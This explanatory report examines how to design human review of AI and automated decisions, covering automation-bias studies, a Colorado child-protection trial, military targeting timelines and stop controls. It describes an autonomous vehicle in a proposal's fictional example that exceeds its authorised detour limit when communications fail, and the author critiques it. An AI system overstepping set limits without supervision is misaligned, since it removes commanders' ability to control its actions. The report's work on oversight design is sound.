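Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two milder versions on 199 people, who had to choose ingredients that would make a meal lower in carbohydrates. Some participants had to choose before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. All three designs required a little more thinking than showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away, and overall they reduced how often people accepted wrong suggestions. Participants disliked them, though, and gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most.

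*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional finding before seeing the tool's output were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. The extra step didn't make them slower.

Having reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's advice helps them reject bad advice, but it also leads them to reject some good advice. Suppose an AI system is right in 90 cases out of 100. If judging first leads reviewers to reject three more of its ten wrong answers but also five more of its 90 right ones, the result is two more errors overall. With a system that is right in only 60 cases, judging first could easily reduce errors. To choose the order sensibly, an agency needs a rough idea of how often the system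 and the reviewers are each right on their own.

Making reviewers wait before they use AI is a weak substitute for having them record their own judgment first. The organisers of the War College game discouraged the team from using AI at the outset because of what they had seen in earlier experiments, but the team still anchored on Donovan's plan. Wilcox and Metcalf advise officers to think a problem through before "running it by" the software. Writing down even a rough plan would have given the team something to compare with Donovan's.

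Independent thinking also fails if the person and the software overlook the same thing. In another War College exercise that month, army strategists had to propose a US response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their proposals never mentioned Taiwan, and neither did Donovan, which had only the scenario and their papers. The exercise's lead facilitator noticed the omission.

### A risk score for child-protection workers

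The best evidence from real work comes from a randomised trial at a child-protection agency in Colorado. The trial, reported in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026), ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children.

On weekday mornings, teams of about five social workers reviewed new reports of possible abuse or neglect and chose about 30 percent of the families to investigate. Someone first read the report aloud. Then, if the family was in the treatment group, a worker looked up a score from 1 to 20 for each child. The score predicted the child's risk of being placed in foster care within two years, based mostly on the family's past contact with the agency. It did not take the new report into account. The screen showed no explanation or recommendation, and the workers were free to ignore the score. They wrote it down in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could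 have seen it.

Children in the treatment group later had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. If the tool had no effect, a difference at least that large would still appear about 7 percent of the time. Grimon and Mills also combined six hospital measures linked to maltreatment into an index of harm, which fell by 0.05 standard deviations. Children the agency placed in foster care scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on this index than the other children. The drop in the index was only just statistically significant, and the researchers had specified the six measures in advance but not the index. The result is promising but needs repeating elsewhere.

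More surprisingly, workers who had the score didn't investigate more families overall or investigate high-scoring children more often. But investigators found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited when the team had a score, compared with 6 percent when it didn't, so the teams had become better at choosing whom to investigate. Teams with the score mentioned siblings and custody somewhat more often in their meeting notes and used more words about time, such as "prior" and "new". Most of the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty about the child's situation.

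Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers the effort of piecing together the family's history, so they could concentrate on what the caller had just reported. Discussions didn't get significantly longer. They can't rule out that any number on a screen would have reminded people to think about the past. The group may also have mattered as much as the score, because each team had to decide unanimously and the members could question one another.

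The trial compared workers who had the tool only with workers who didn't, though it is sometimes cited as proof that workers with the tool also beat the algorithm alone. Letting the algorithm decide alone was legally and practically impossible, so Grimon and Mills used the trial's data to estimate how it would have done. They conclude that workers with the tool would probably have done better, but this depends on assumptions about what would have happened to children whom the algorithm would have treated differently.

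### Why people and AI often do worse together

Colorado is not typical. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. The shortfall was 0.23 on a standardised scale, where 0.2 usually counts as small. The losses came when people had to make decisions, and results were significantly better when they had to create something, such as a piece of text.

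How well people and AI did together depended largely on which was more accurate alone. In one experiment, people sorted pictures of birds correctly 81 percent of the time and the AI 73 percent, and together they reached 90 percent. In another, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time and the AI 73 percent, but together they reached only 69 percent. The people often couldn't tell when the AI was wrong, so some of their corrections replaced right answers with wrong ones.

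The social workers in Colorado had an advantage over the people reading hotel reviews, because they had heard the new report, which the algorithm didn't have. They also knew what the score was based on, and therefore what it left out. A child with no history could have a low score and still need a visit the same day if the caller had described clear sexual abuse. Before building a review screen, the designer should therefore ask what information the reviewer will have that the system lacks. If there is none, a better layout probably won't help much, and the agency would have to give the reviewer another source of evidence or question whether the review is worth having.

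People also differ in how they respond to AI advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2023, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They asked participants to identify aircraft, showed some of them advice from a human or an AI system, and let them change their answers. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice even when they should have taken it, a pattern called algorithm aversion. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias. Reliance levelled off at the highest levels of knowledge.

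Whether people took the advice also depended on how difficult the task was and how competent the adviser, human or AI, was said to be. A line on the screen about how thoroughly the system has been tested may therefore change decisions as much as the output itself. Most participants were members of the public answering a survey, with no real aircraft at risk. Horowitz and Kahn argue that this matters little, because fairly junior personnel do such identification work and there's no reason to expect them to behave differently. But trained operators get practice and feedback, which could change how they treat advice.

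A short warning about automation bias may not do much good if knowing a little about AI can make people over-rely on it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, make a related criticism of the EU's law, which requires suppliers, but not the agencies running the systems, to help overseers stay aware of the bias. They point out that system design and working conditions also cause the bias, and that the agency controls many of those conditions. A breach of the duty would also be hard to prove, because for many decisions nobody knows what an unbiased reviewer would have concluded. They want the technical standards under the act to refer to current research on how people work with AI, which could at least push suppliers towards testing a layout on real users.

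### Uncertainty, age, sources and contrary evidence

A confidence figure takes a second or two to read. It is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten of the outputs marked 90 percent turn out to be right. Reviewers also have to use it, and they will probably talk about whatever the designer makes largest on the screen. The screen in Colorado showed each child's estimated chance of removal in the bottom left corner, but workers seem to have discussed only the 1-to-20 score. A score of 15 meant a 14 percent chance of removal, while a score of 20 meant 48 percent. The workers knew that the scale was uneven, but a team that treated 15 and 20 as close together would badly misjudge the difference in risk.

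Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither showing the AI's confidence nor adding an explanation made a significant difference on average. One reason may be that a plausible explanation can accompany a wrong answer as easily as a right one. Explanations also take longer to read than a confidence score. They are more useful when they point to something the reviewer can check, such as a line in a document or part of an image.

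Confidence figures also leave out a common kind of error. Software may give 99 percent confidence that a building matches a database entry when the entry is ten years out of date. The screen therefore needs to show the date of the last real-world check next to the label. The date takes almost no time to read. Finding it may take much longer, but that happens before the reviewer opens the case.

Following a link to a source, such as a transcript or satellite image, may take half a minute, so checking every claim in a 30-claim report could take a quarter of an hour. Few reviewers will do that for every case, but links let them check the two or three claims that the decision depends on.

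Contrary evidence is the hardest to display, because the software has to find it first. In the Minab case, according to The Decoder, investigators treated the analyst's missed note about the school as one of two central failures. A good screen would have put the note beside the word "military". Software can also be told to argue against its own recommendation, but that adds to what the reviewer must read. If it always produces three objections, however weak, people will learn to skip them. Objections from an independent source, such as a dissenting analyst, deserve the most prominent place.

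### The report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulating in the US military identified the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East as components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

According to CNN's sources, as reported in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other transmissions) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. Aircraft were already in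 the air, and armed personnel were preparing to board, when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and found the mistake. One source said the episode "almost started a war". CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying.

The account comes from four unnamed people, and neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific responded to CNN's requests for comment. If the account is right, the report lost two pieces of information before it reached the people who acted on it. The first was which source supported which claim. An officer would give very different weights to a line in a manifest, an intercepted message and a public web page, even if all three were relevant to a ship's cargo. After the chatbot had merged them, a reader would have seen only the conclusion.

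The second thing lost was the record of who had done the reasoning. A standard intelligence report normally means that an analyst has weighed the sources. When AI put the chatbot's answer into this format, the finding apparently looked like ordinary human analysis, and readers had no obvious reason to ask for more.

In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, Keating (2026) thinks the episode looks like a textbook case of automation bias. That may well describe the analyst, but it fits the officers preparing the boarding less well, because they may not have known that a chatbot was involved. If so, they trusted what looked like a colleague's work. Showing them the sources would have helped, but training them to be suspicious of AI wouldn't have helped much.

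Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who now runs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that poor intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. AI makes it much easier to be confident while seeing less of the sources. CNN also reported that the US military has no single standard for verifying AI-generated information, so the next unit to receive such a report may have no agreed way to check it.

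The source trail could have been a single line next to the claim about the cargo, stating that a chatbot had inferred it from a particular manifest entry and a particular intercept, and that no analyst had confirmed it. An officer could then have asked someone to read those two items before any aircraft took off. The underlying intelligence was available, and officials did eventually look at it, but nothing in the report gave anyone a reason to look sooner.

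The trail of sources has to stay with a conclusion when a person or another program copies it into a new document. Otherwise, the next reader cannot see what the conclusion is based on. The designer can attach the sources to the claim itself and have the software mark any claim that arrives without them. Intelligence agencies also have to hide some sources from people without the right clearance, but the screen can still show each source's type and age, and whether a person has assessed it.

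### Asking for a reason or a second look

Once the reviewer has reached a view, the system can prompt them for a reason. Choosing one from a menu takes a couple of seconds and is easy to do without thinking. Writing a sentence that refers to the evidence may take a minute or two, but it is difficult to do without reading that evidence. The sentence also lets someone checking the case later see what the reviewer relied on.

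Many systems ask for a reason only when the reviewer rejects the output. This makes agreeing the quickest way to clear the queue, and adds to the other pressures that discourage reviewers from rejecting a recommendation. Asking for a reason whether the reviewer accepts or rejects the output removes the imbalance. If that takes too long, the agency can ask for one in every serious case and in a random sample of the rest, without telling the reviewer beforehand which cases are in the sample.

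Participants in Buçinca's study disliked the designs that worked best. Faas and colleagues found that people overseeing AI want to contribute something meaningful and to talk to others doing the same job. Reviewers who see a form as pointless will probably paste the same sentence into every case. Reviewers have more incentive to write something useful if a supervisor reads their reasons and replies to some of them.

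Having a second person repeat the whole review doubles the staff time, and a group can take even more. About a quarter of the Colorado teams' decisions took at least 15 minutes, and with five people in the room, each of those took more than an hour of staff time. The agency accepted this because a wrong decision could leave a child in danger.

The second reviewer should see the evidence before the first reviewer's conclusion, for the same reason that the first should form a view before seeing the AI's. An agency can save time by sending the second reviewer only the cases where the first reviewer and the AI disagree, or where the decision can't be reversed. Disagreement alone is a poor filter because it misses every case where the AI misled the first reviewer into agreeing with it.

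### An asylum screen, redesigned

The Home Office's tool for summarising asylum interviews is a good candidate for redesign because, in the pilot, its summaries had no references to the transcript. If a caseworker's screen showed the summary at the top, followed by a link to the 50-page transcript and a box for the decision, a caseworker in a hurry could enter a decision without opening the transcript.

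A better screen would show only the transcript at first. After reading it, the caseworker would write a short note on what the claimant fears, who they fear, and which points seem doubtful. The summary would then appear next to the note. Each sentence in the summary would link to the transcript passages it is based on, and the software would mark any sentence for which it couldn't find a passage.

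Links don't reveal what a summary has left out, so a second panel would show the parts of the transcript that no sentence in the summary refers to. Most of these would be introductions, repeated questions and the like. But if the claimant described being tortured on page 31 and the summary omitted it, that passage would be in the panel.

The screen would show the source and date of country information, and put evidence for and against the claim side by side. The software would not suggest an outcome. The caseworker would enter the decision and the reasons, citing the transcript instead of the summary, and the software could then draft the letter. If the caseworker planned to refuse the claim and the first note conflicted with the summary on an important point, a colleague would read the relevant passages without knowing the planned outcome.

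The pilot gives some idea of how much time this would take. If the summary saved caseworkers 23 minutes, or 32 percent of their time on the transcript, they had been spending about 72 minutes on it. The other estimates below are rough guesses.

| Change | Extra time per case | Mistake it is meant to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript before summary | Up to 23 minutes, the whole saving | The caseworker relies on the summary alone |
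| Short note before the summary appears | A few minutes | The summary's version replaces the caseworker's own |
| Links from each sentence | None, and checking becomes faster | The summary distorts or invents a statement |
| Panel of unused passages | A few minutes | The summary omits something important |
| Dates and evidence on both sides | A minute or two | The caseworker relies on an old or one-sided account of the country |
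| Colleague's reading of disputed passages | Perhaps 15 minutes, in a few cases | The caseworker settles a doubtful point too quickly |

The first change accounts for most of the added time, and a manager with a long backlog might reject it. A quicker version would show the summary straight away but keep the links and the panel of unused passages. The Home Office could give each version to a group of caseworkers, with the same transcripts and some deliberately faulty summaries, and compare how many faults each group found. If the quicker version did as well, caseworkers could keep most of the 23 minutes saved.

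## Allowing enough time in urgent decisions

A caseworker can spend 15 minutes on a doubtful passage in a transcript, but an officer defending a ship may have only seconds to act. Even a well-designed screen is little help if the weapon has to fire before anyone can read it. Before an armed force promises that a person will approve an urgent action, it should work out how long that person would have to decide.

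### Calculating review time

Review time is what the reviewer has for one decision after all the unavoidable delays:

review time = deadline − detection − processing − display − communication − execution

The deadline is the last moment at which the action can still work, counted from the start of the event. Detection lasts until a sensor picks up the object. Processing lasts while software and analysts turn the signal into a track, a label or a recommendation. Display lasts until the reviewer notices the result on the screen. Communication includes the time to get the question to whoever has the authority to decide and to get the answer back. Execution lasts from the order to its effect, including the weapon's flight.

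The table shows two invented cases. In the first, an enemy fires a missile at a ship from 30 kilometres away. The missile flies just above the sea at 300 metres a second, so the ship's radar can't detect it until it comes over the horizon, 21 kilometres out. The crew want to hit it 9 kilometres out, to leave room for a second shot. In the second case, a lorry carrying a missile launcher stops beside a road. Judging from experience, it will probably drive off after about 25 minutes.

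| | Missile approaching a ship | Launcher on a lorry |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 70 seconds | 25 minutes |
| Detection | 30 seconds | 4 minutes |
| Processing | 8 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Display | 4 seconds | 1 minute |
| Communication | 3 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Execution | 15 seconds | 6 minutes |
| Review time | 10 seconds | 8 minutes |

In ten seconds, the ship's officer can check one or two facts already on the screen, such as whether the track is heading for the ship at a missile's speed or whether it is answering the radio signal that asks friendly aircraft to identify themselves. The officer has no time to consult another ship or question how the software arrived at its label.

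If the missile flew twice as fast, the deadline would fall to 35 seconds and detection time to 15, but the other delays would still total 30 seconds. Detection and the other delays would together exceed the deadline by 10 seconds, so human approval would be impossible regardless of training.

Eight minutes is enough for some real checks. *Team reduces civilian casualties with exact targeting* (Stutz, 2003) describes how the American-led team that handled urgent targets in Iraq in 2003 estimated the risk to civilians before each strike and then looked for ways to reduce it, such as using a different weapon. If those steps took four minutes, the officer could use the other four to check the location against the no-strike list and compare the drone video with data from a second sensor. The officer probably couldn't find out who supplied the original tip about the lorry, or how reliable they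 were.

A planner should use the time each step takes when it runs slowly in this calculation, not its average time. If the ship's communications usually take three seconds but take nine on one occasion in ten, the officer will sometimes have only four seconds. The result also applies to one decision at a time, so if two missiles arrived together, the officer would have roughly half as long for each.

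The calculation can also show where to find more time. If an armed aircraft were already circling near the lorry, execution might take two minutes instead of six, and the officer would have 12 minutes for review. Faster software can also help if the time it saves goes to the reviewer.

### Deadlines that events set and deadlines that managers set

The driver decides when the lorry leaves. But suppose a commander orders staff to hit every such lorry within 15 minutes of its stopping. The unavoidable delays take 17 minutes, so the order leaves no time for review, even though the lorry will probably stay for another ten minutes.

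A planner can tell the two kinds of urgency apart by asking what happens if the decision comes late. The deadline comes from events if the missile would hit the ship or the launcher would escape, and from somebody in the organisation if the only result would be a worse figure in a report.

Many deadlines are set partly by events and partly by choice. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Compressing the Kill Chain* (2003) reported that the US Air Force wanted to strike mobile and emerging targets in fewer than ten minutes, a priority of its chief of staff, General John Jumper. The Air Force had a good reason to hurry, because such targets do get away, but ten minutes is a round number and some targets will stay much longer. The later goal for Maven, a thousand targeting decisions an hour, has even less to do with how long any one target will stay.

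UK Defence Journal quotes a report in which British practitioners argued that slowing down for legal and ethical safeguards "presents an unacceptable risk on the battlefield".

They are right that delay has a downside, but a force can weigh it against the benefit of checking. In another invented example, 5 percent of the lorries that software flags as launchers are something else, and a three-minute check would catch half of these errors. For every 100 flagged lorries, the check would prevent 2.5 wrong strikes. If one in ten of the 95 real launchers drove off during the check, the force would also miss 9.5 launchers. The check would be worthwhile only if a wrong strike were at least 3.8 times as bad as a missed launcher (9.5 ÷ 2.5).

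Killing a family in a lorry is surely more than 3.8 times as bad as losing track of a launcher that a drone may find again an hour later, but perhaps not if the launcher is about to fire on a city.

### British-led and American-led shifts in 2003

The main evidence that slower approval can be safer is the clean record of the British-led shifts in the air operations centre during the invasion of Iraq. In a study quoted in *Kill Chain*, Lieutenant Colonel John Fyfe contrasted these shifts with the American leaders, who pressed ahead at full speed. He credited the British officers' "more reserved, conservative personalities" with a "very positive dampening effect" on the pace, and noted that the British officer in charge had many times stopped the operation from moving too quickly.

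Fyfe was a senior duty officer for offensive operations in the same centre, according to Barnes & Noble's description of the study. This put him in a good position to compare the shifts, but it also meant he was judging colleagues, and he relied largely on draft lessons, briefings, interviews and his own experience.

The British worked under stricter rules of engagement and may also have had different targets, since nobody assigned targets to the shifts at random. *Kill Chain* gives no count of strikes for either group. If the British-led shifts had approved 50 strikes, for instance, a record with no serious incidents would still be statistically compatible with a true rate of nearly 6 percent. There is also no count of the targets that escaped while officers were thinking.

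The comparison is better evidence about what caused the urgency. The two groups worked in the same centre during the same war, and one found time to reconsider, so at least part of the other group's faster pace was probably a choice.

### Less than five minutes on the USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 civilians. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) includes a review by Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that explains how the captain ran out of time.

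The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. At one point the ship turned so sharply that it heeled over. The aircraft was approaching at five or six miles a minute and didn't answer radio warnings. Captain Rogers had to act before it came much closer than ten miles, partly to stay outside the range of any missile it might be carrying. He had less than five minutes to decide after learning of the possible threat.

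His crew made two serious mistakes in that time. An operator picked up a military identification code that intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14 fighters, and announced that the aircraft was an F-14. He had aimed his equipment at the airfield, and it didn't follow the aircraft automatically, so the code may have come from another plane. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the control room questioned the identification.

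The second mistake was about altitude. The captain received correct figures until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Then a crew member reported that it was descending, as an attacking fighter might, when it was climbing. Three others supported him, though it isn't clear whether they had checked for themselves. Twenty to thirty seconds after the first report of a descent, the captain decided to fire.

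Someone could have checked this even in 20 seconds by comparing two altitude readings taken a few seconds apart. Crowe thought a senior officer should confirm any important report that arrives just as the captain is about to fire. He also suggested showing "ascending" or "descending" on the ship's large display. Both measures make better use of the available time.

Crowe doubted that the correct altitude would have changed the decision, and concluded that Rogers had acted reasonably. He may have been right, since an attacker could also have been climbing at that distance. But he wasn't a detached judge, because he had earlier given the public a wrong account himself. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, he had said that the airliner was diving at more than 500 miles an hour, and the investigation contradicted both the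 dive and the speed.

The crew of another American warship, the USS Sides, was tracking the same aircraft and identified it as non-hostile seconds before the Vincennes fired, according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*. A crew could therefore identify the aircraft correctly in time, at least if it wasn't in a gun battle.

Crootof considers automation bias a primary cause, because the ship's Aegis combat system showed the airliner with a fighter's icon. The investigation supports this only in part. Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, so the F-14 label began with an operator's judgment. The system's altitude data were accurate, but the crew misread them. The captain seems to have trusted mostly his crew, which Crowe thought unavoidable in combat.

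The ship's location also affected how long the captain had to decide. Aegis has a long-range radar that normally gives a crew extra time to gather information, but Crowe noted that much of this advantage disappears close to an airfield. Sending a ship to fight near a civilian flight path can therefore reduce the time its captain has to identify an approaching airliner.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

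On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The battery's software had misclassified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars such as the battery's own.

The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

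The board found several other contributing causes. The aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew didn't have a full picture of the surrounding airspace. The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile was too broad, because it was based on weapons from around the world rather than the threat Iraq posed.

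On 2 April 2003, a Patriot unit mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. In a 2005 review, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded that the Patriot had performed well against ballistic missiles. But the batteries had engaged only nine missiles, while coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly aircraft passing so many batteries, even a very rare error was likely to kill someone.

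The panel said the Patriot operated largely automatically, which suits a heavy missile attack, and called for operators to be more involved. That would help only if the operators had something to add. A person was in the loop when the Patriot shot down the Tornado, but the Patriot crew had little outside information that could have made them doubt the system.

### Deciding in advance

If the calculated time for a human decision is a few seconds or less, people have to authorise the action in advance, while there is still time to consult lawyers and engineers.

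*Meaningful human command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes a formal version, the "advance control directive". The commander would first work with the system in training, trials and simulations. A simulation can slow down a system that defends against cyberattacks, so that the commander can work through each decision at human speed. It can also speed up an undersea drone that does almost nothing for days, because people stop paying attention when so little happens. The commander would then sign a directive stating what the system may do, including what it should do when inaction could be wrong. For example, someone should decide in advance whether a surveillance vessel may reveal its position to help citizens on a stranded boat.

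Devitt borrows the idea from medicine, where patients sign advance care directives about the treatment they want if they can no longer decide. These directives have helped somewhat, for instance with dementia patients, but Devitt cites extensive evidence that they often fail to affect the outcomes that matter. Conditions change quickly near the end of life, and few conversations beforehand are detailed enough to cover what happens.

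Devitt replies that an autonomous system, unlike a patient, can't change its mind and can have a limited set of functions. The second point is much stronger than the first. Care directives often fail because the situation differs from what the patient imagined, and a machine that sticks to its instructions doesn't solve that problem. It may make it worse, since a doctor can notice that a directive doesn't fit the case.

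So the risk of an advance authorisation depends on limits such as its duration and area. In another invented example, a commander authorises an air-defence system to fire by itself for six hours, in an area that ten friendly or civilian aircraft cross each hour. If the system mistakes one aircraft in a thousand for a missile, the chance of at least one wrong attack is about 6 percent. Limiting the authorisation to one hour would reduce that chance to about 1 percent. Choosing a smaller area with fewer flights would also reduce it.

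Limits on the type of target instead affect how likely the system is to make a mistake about each aircraft. The software's broad definition of an anti-radiation missile was in effect a badly drawn limit. Somebody chose it without time pressure, long before the Patriot crew had one minute to decide. A definition based on Iraqi weapons might have excluded the Tornado.

The commander also needs to know when the assumptions behind the authorisation no longer hold. If opening an air route doubles the number of flights, the risk in this example roughly doubles too. The authorisation should therefore end automatically when its time runs out or one of its assumptions fails, so that it continues only if someone decides to renew it.

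### Meaningful human command

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes delegating more than this. It argues that meaningful human control, as usually understood, requires an operator who can watch a system and intervene. This gives up much of the speed that makes autonomy useful, and it depends on radio links that an enemy can jam. The paper would instead extend mission command, which many Western armies use with their own soldiers, to autonomous systems. The commander explains the purpose, the limits and the desired result, and the subordinate decides how to achieve it.

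In their fictional example, a robot vehicle has to take a wounded soldier to hospital during a battle. It offers three routes to the commander, who chooses a partly covered one and tells it to put concealment ahead of speed. If a detour would add more than 5 percent to the journey, the vehicle must report with a recommendation. On a dusty stretch of track, it slows down to stay hidden. This adds 2 or 3 percent, which is within its authority.

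Then a fallen tree blocks the way, and the detour would add 7 percent. The vehicle tries to send a request for approval, but the message doesn't get through, so the vehicle takes the detour. The commander approves the detour partway through, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

Hepworth and colleagues present this as mission command working well. That may be true for an ambulance, because stopping in a communications dead zone could have killed the patient. But the vehicle exceeded its limit when nobody could supervise it. A weapon that did the same could attack something its commander had never authorised, and later approval would not undo the harm.

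A force that adopts this idea should therefore separate preferences, such as avoiding delay, from hard limits on whom or what the system may attack. The system can set aside a preference to serve the commander's wider purpose, but it should obey the hard limits when communications fail, even if the mission fails as a result.

They also concede that the mutual trust that mission command depends on doesn't extend to machines, and that shared understanding between people and machines is an open research problem. The proposal seems most convincing for jobs like transport, where a wrong choice usually means losing time or equipment. They intend it for all military AI but haven't tested it, and a fictional example that ends well can't show how often a machine would misinterpret its commander's intent.

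### Can anyone press stop in time?

Supervised autonomy, with a human on the loop, still requires time for the supervisor to intervene, so it may be a weaker compromise than it appears when there is too little time for approval. The supervisor has to notice what the system is about to do, realise that it is wrong and press the control, and the signal has to reach the weapon.

In the ship example, suppose the system fires at the end of the ten-second review period unless the officer objects. The calculation allowed four seconds before that period for the alert to appear and the officer to notice it. If the officer has spent six hours watching an automatic system, this might take ten seconds, leaving four to find a reason to object. That may be enough to recognise an obvious mistake, such as a track that belongs to the ship's own helicopter, but not a subtle one.

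After launch, a stop control works only if the crew can divert or destroy the interceptor in flight. During an attack, few officers would press a control that shuts down the ship's entire defence, so they should be able to cancel one engagement and leave the rest of the system running.

A force can test whether a stop control is usable by inserting false tracks into exercises without warning the supervisor. It should include some when the supervisor is busy and the link is slow, and count how often the stop command arrives in time. Average reaction time is a poor measure because a supervisor who is usually quick can still be too late in one case out of five. If the command often arrives too late, the force should treat the system as one that acts alone and limit it accordingly.

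### Waiting as the default

A force can also make inaction the default when a person is unsure or runs out of time. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, but a real anti-radiation missile could have destroyed the battery in the meantime.

The best-known case of a person choosing to wait is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a computerised warning system reported American missile launches. Keating recalls that people sometimes credit Petrov with saving the world because he correctly judged the alarm to be false and didn't pass it on as an attack. Petrov later said that the system had reported only five missiles. He thought a real first strike would involve many more, and he didn't fully trust the new system. Ground radar found no missiles. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight on clouds as launches.

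Petrov had two advantages over the Patriot crew. He knew roughly what a real attack should look like, which gave him a reason for doubt that didn't come from the warning system. He could also expect better evidence within minutes, since real missiles would soon come within radar range. Waiting is most useful when new information will arrive before the deadline, and a planner can check in advance whether it will for each type of decision.

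It would be unwise to expect every officer to do as well. Petrov is famous because he was right, and there is no record of how often other officers in his position would have passed the alarm on. His choice was also risky because, if the missiles had been real, Soviet leaders would have lost some of the few minutes they had to respond.

Civilian agencies can usually wait for a human decision, because most of their deadlines come from backlogs and service targets. While a case waits, the default should be whatever does least harm if the software is wrong. A benefits office could keep paying a claimant suspected of fraud until a caseworker had looked at the case. But a child-protection agency should pass an unanswered report of immediate danger to another worker, because a delay could leave a child with an abuser overnight.

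### Declining to use the system

Sometimes none of these options is safe enough because there is no time for approval, the conditions are too varied to authorise in advance, the stop control is too slow, and waiting is too dangerous. The force can then decide not to use the system in that place or for that purpose. Devitt reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross wants a general ban on autonomous weapons that select people as targets and use force against them.

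A refusal can be narrower than that. After the Tornado was lost, for example, a commander might have kept automatic fire for ballistic missiles but required a second source before anyone fired at a suspected anti-radiation missile. The loss of the F/A-18 shows that these restrictions wouldn't have prevented every error.

Doing without a system can also lead to deaths. A ship that can't use automatic defences is easier to sink, so its commander may have to keep it farther from the enemy or give up the mission. If the ship is near a busy airport, moving away would also give the crew more time to identify each aircraft, so they might then be able to approve each shot.

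## Giving reviewers the knowledge and authority to disagree

A reviewer with a clear interface and plenty of time can still approve a wrong output. They may not know enough to recognise the mistake, or they may recognise it but find rejecting it difficult, risky or pointless. An agency that buys well-designed software still has to prepare the people who use it and fix the conditions they work in.

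### Knowing enough to spot a mistake

Subject knowledge lets a reviewer notice that an answer is odd. An asylum caseworker who knows which militia controls a province will notice when a summary names the wrong one, but someone hired last month to clear a backlog probably won't.

Reviewers also have to know how their particular system fails, which general warnings don't teach them. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and even after explicit instructions to verify the output. He also cites a study in which London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct at three times the true rate, so at most a third of the matches can have been right. An officer who knew that figure would probably have treated a match as a weak lead.

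Better training would give reviewers old cases for which the agency knows the correct answer, including some with the system's typical mistakes, and then show them which mistakes they missed. Someone has to keep a record of the system's errors to make this possible.

A reviewer who suspects a mistake needs a source of independent evidence, such as a second database, a phone number or the right to question the claimant. Detroit police arrested a man solely because of a facial recognition match that, according to Green, was clearly incorrect. It was the first known arrest of this kind in the United States.

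### Being able to say no

People who spot a mistake need the authority to act on it. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 percent of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the EDPS points out that the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. Even reviewers with formal authority may hold back because they fear the consequences if the system turns out to have been right. An agency can reduce this fear by stating in writing that it won't punish reviewers for a reasoned override that proves wrong.

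Authority over a decision is of limited use if the reviewer can't get the underlying record corrected. In October 2024 the Home Office replaced its border watch-list system with Helios, which nobody has described as AI. A dedicated team had previously corrected wrong records in real time. Under Helios, only the owner of the original data could do so, and there was no proper channel for telling the owner. The Home Office also told staff to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it virtually impossible to identify whose record was wrong. In the first ten days, staff sent 87 correction requests to the old team, which could no longer act on them. A temporary reporting system followed only in October 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, describes these failings in *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK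 border* (2026) and says that inaccurate records led to people being wrongly detained for extra checks.

Reviewers also need protection from throughput targets, because a manager who counts only closed cases penalises anyone who spends an hour on a doubtful one. They need to be able to escalate problems to someone who can suspend the tool, preferably outside their line of management, because otherwise a caseworker who keeps seeing the same fault can only correct it case by case.

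An agency can look for signs that one of these is missing:

| What the reviewer needs | How its absence shows |
|---|---|
| Subject knowledge | New staff accept outputs that experienced staff question |
| Training on known errors | Reviewers can't name a mistake the system often makes |
| Independent evidence | Written reasons only repeat the system's output |
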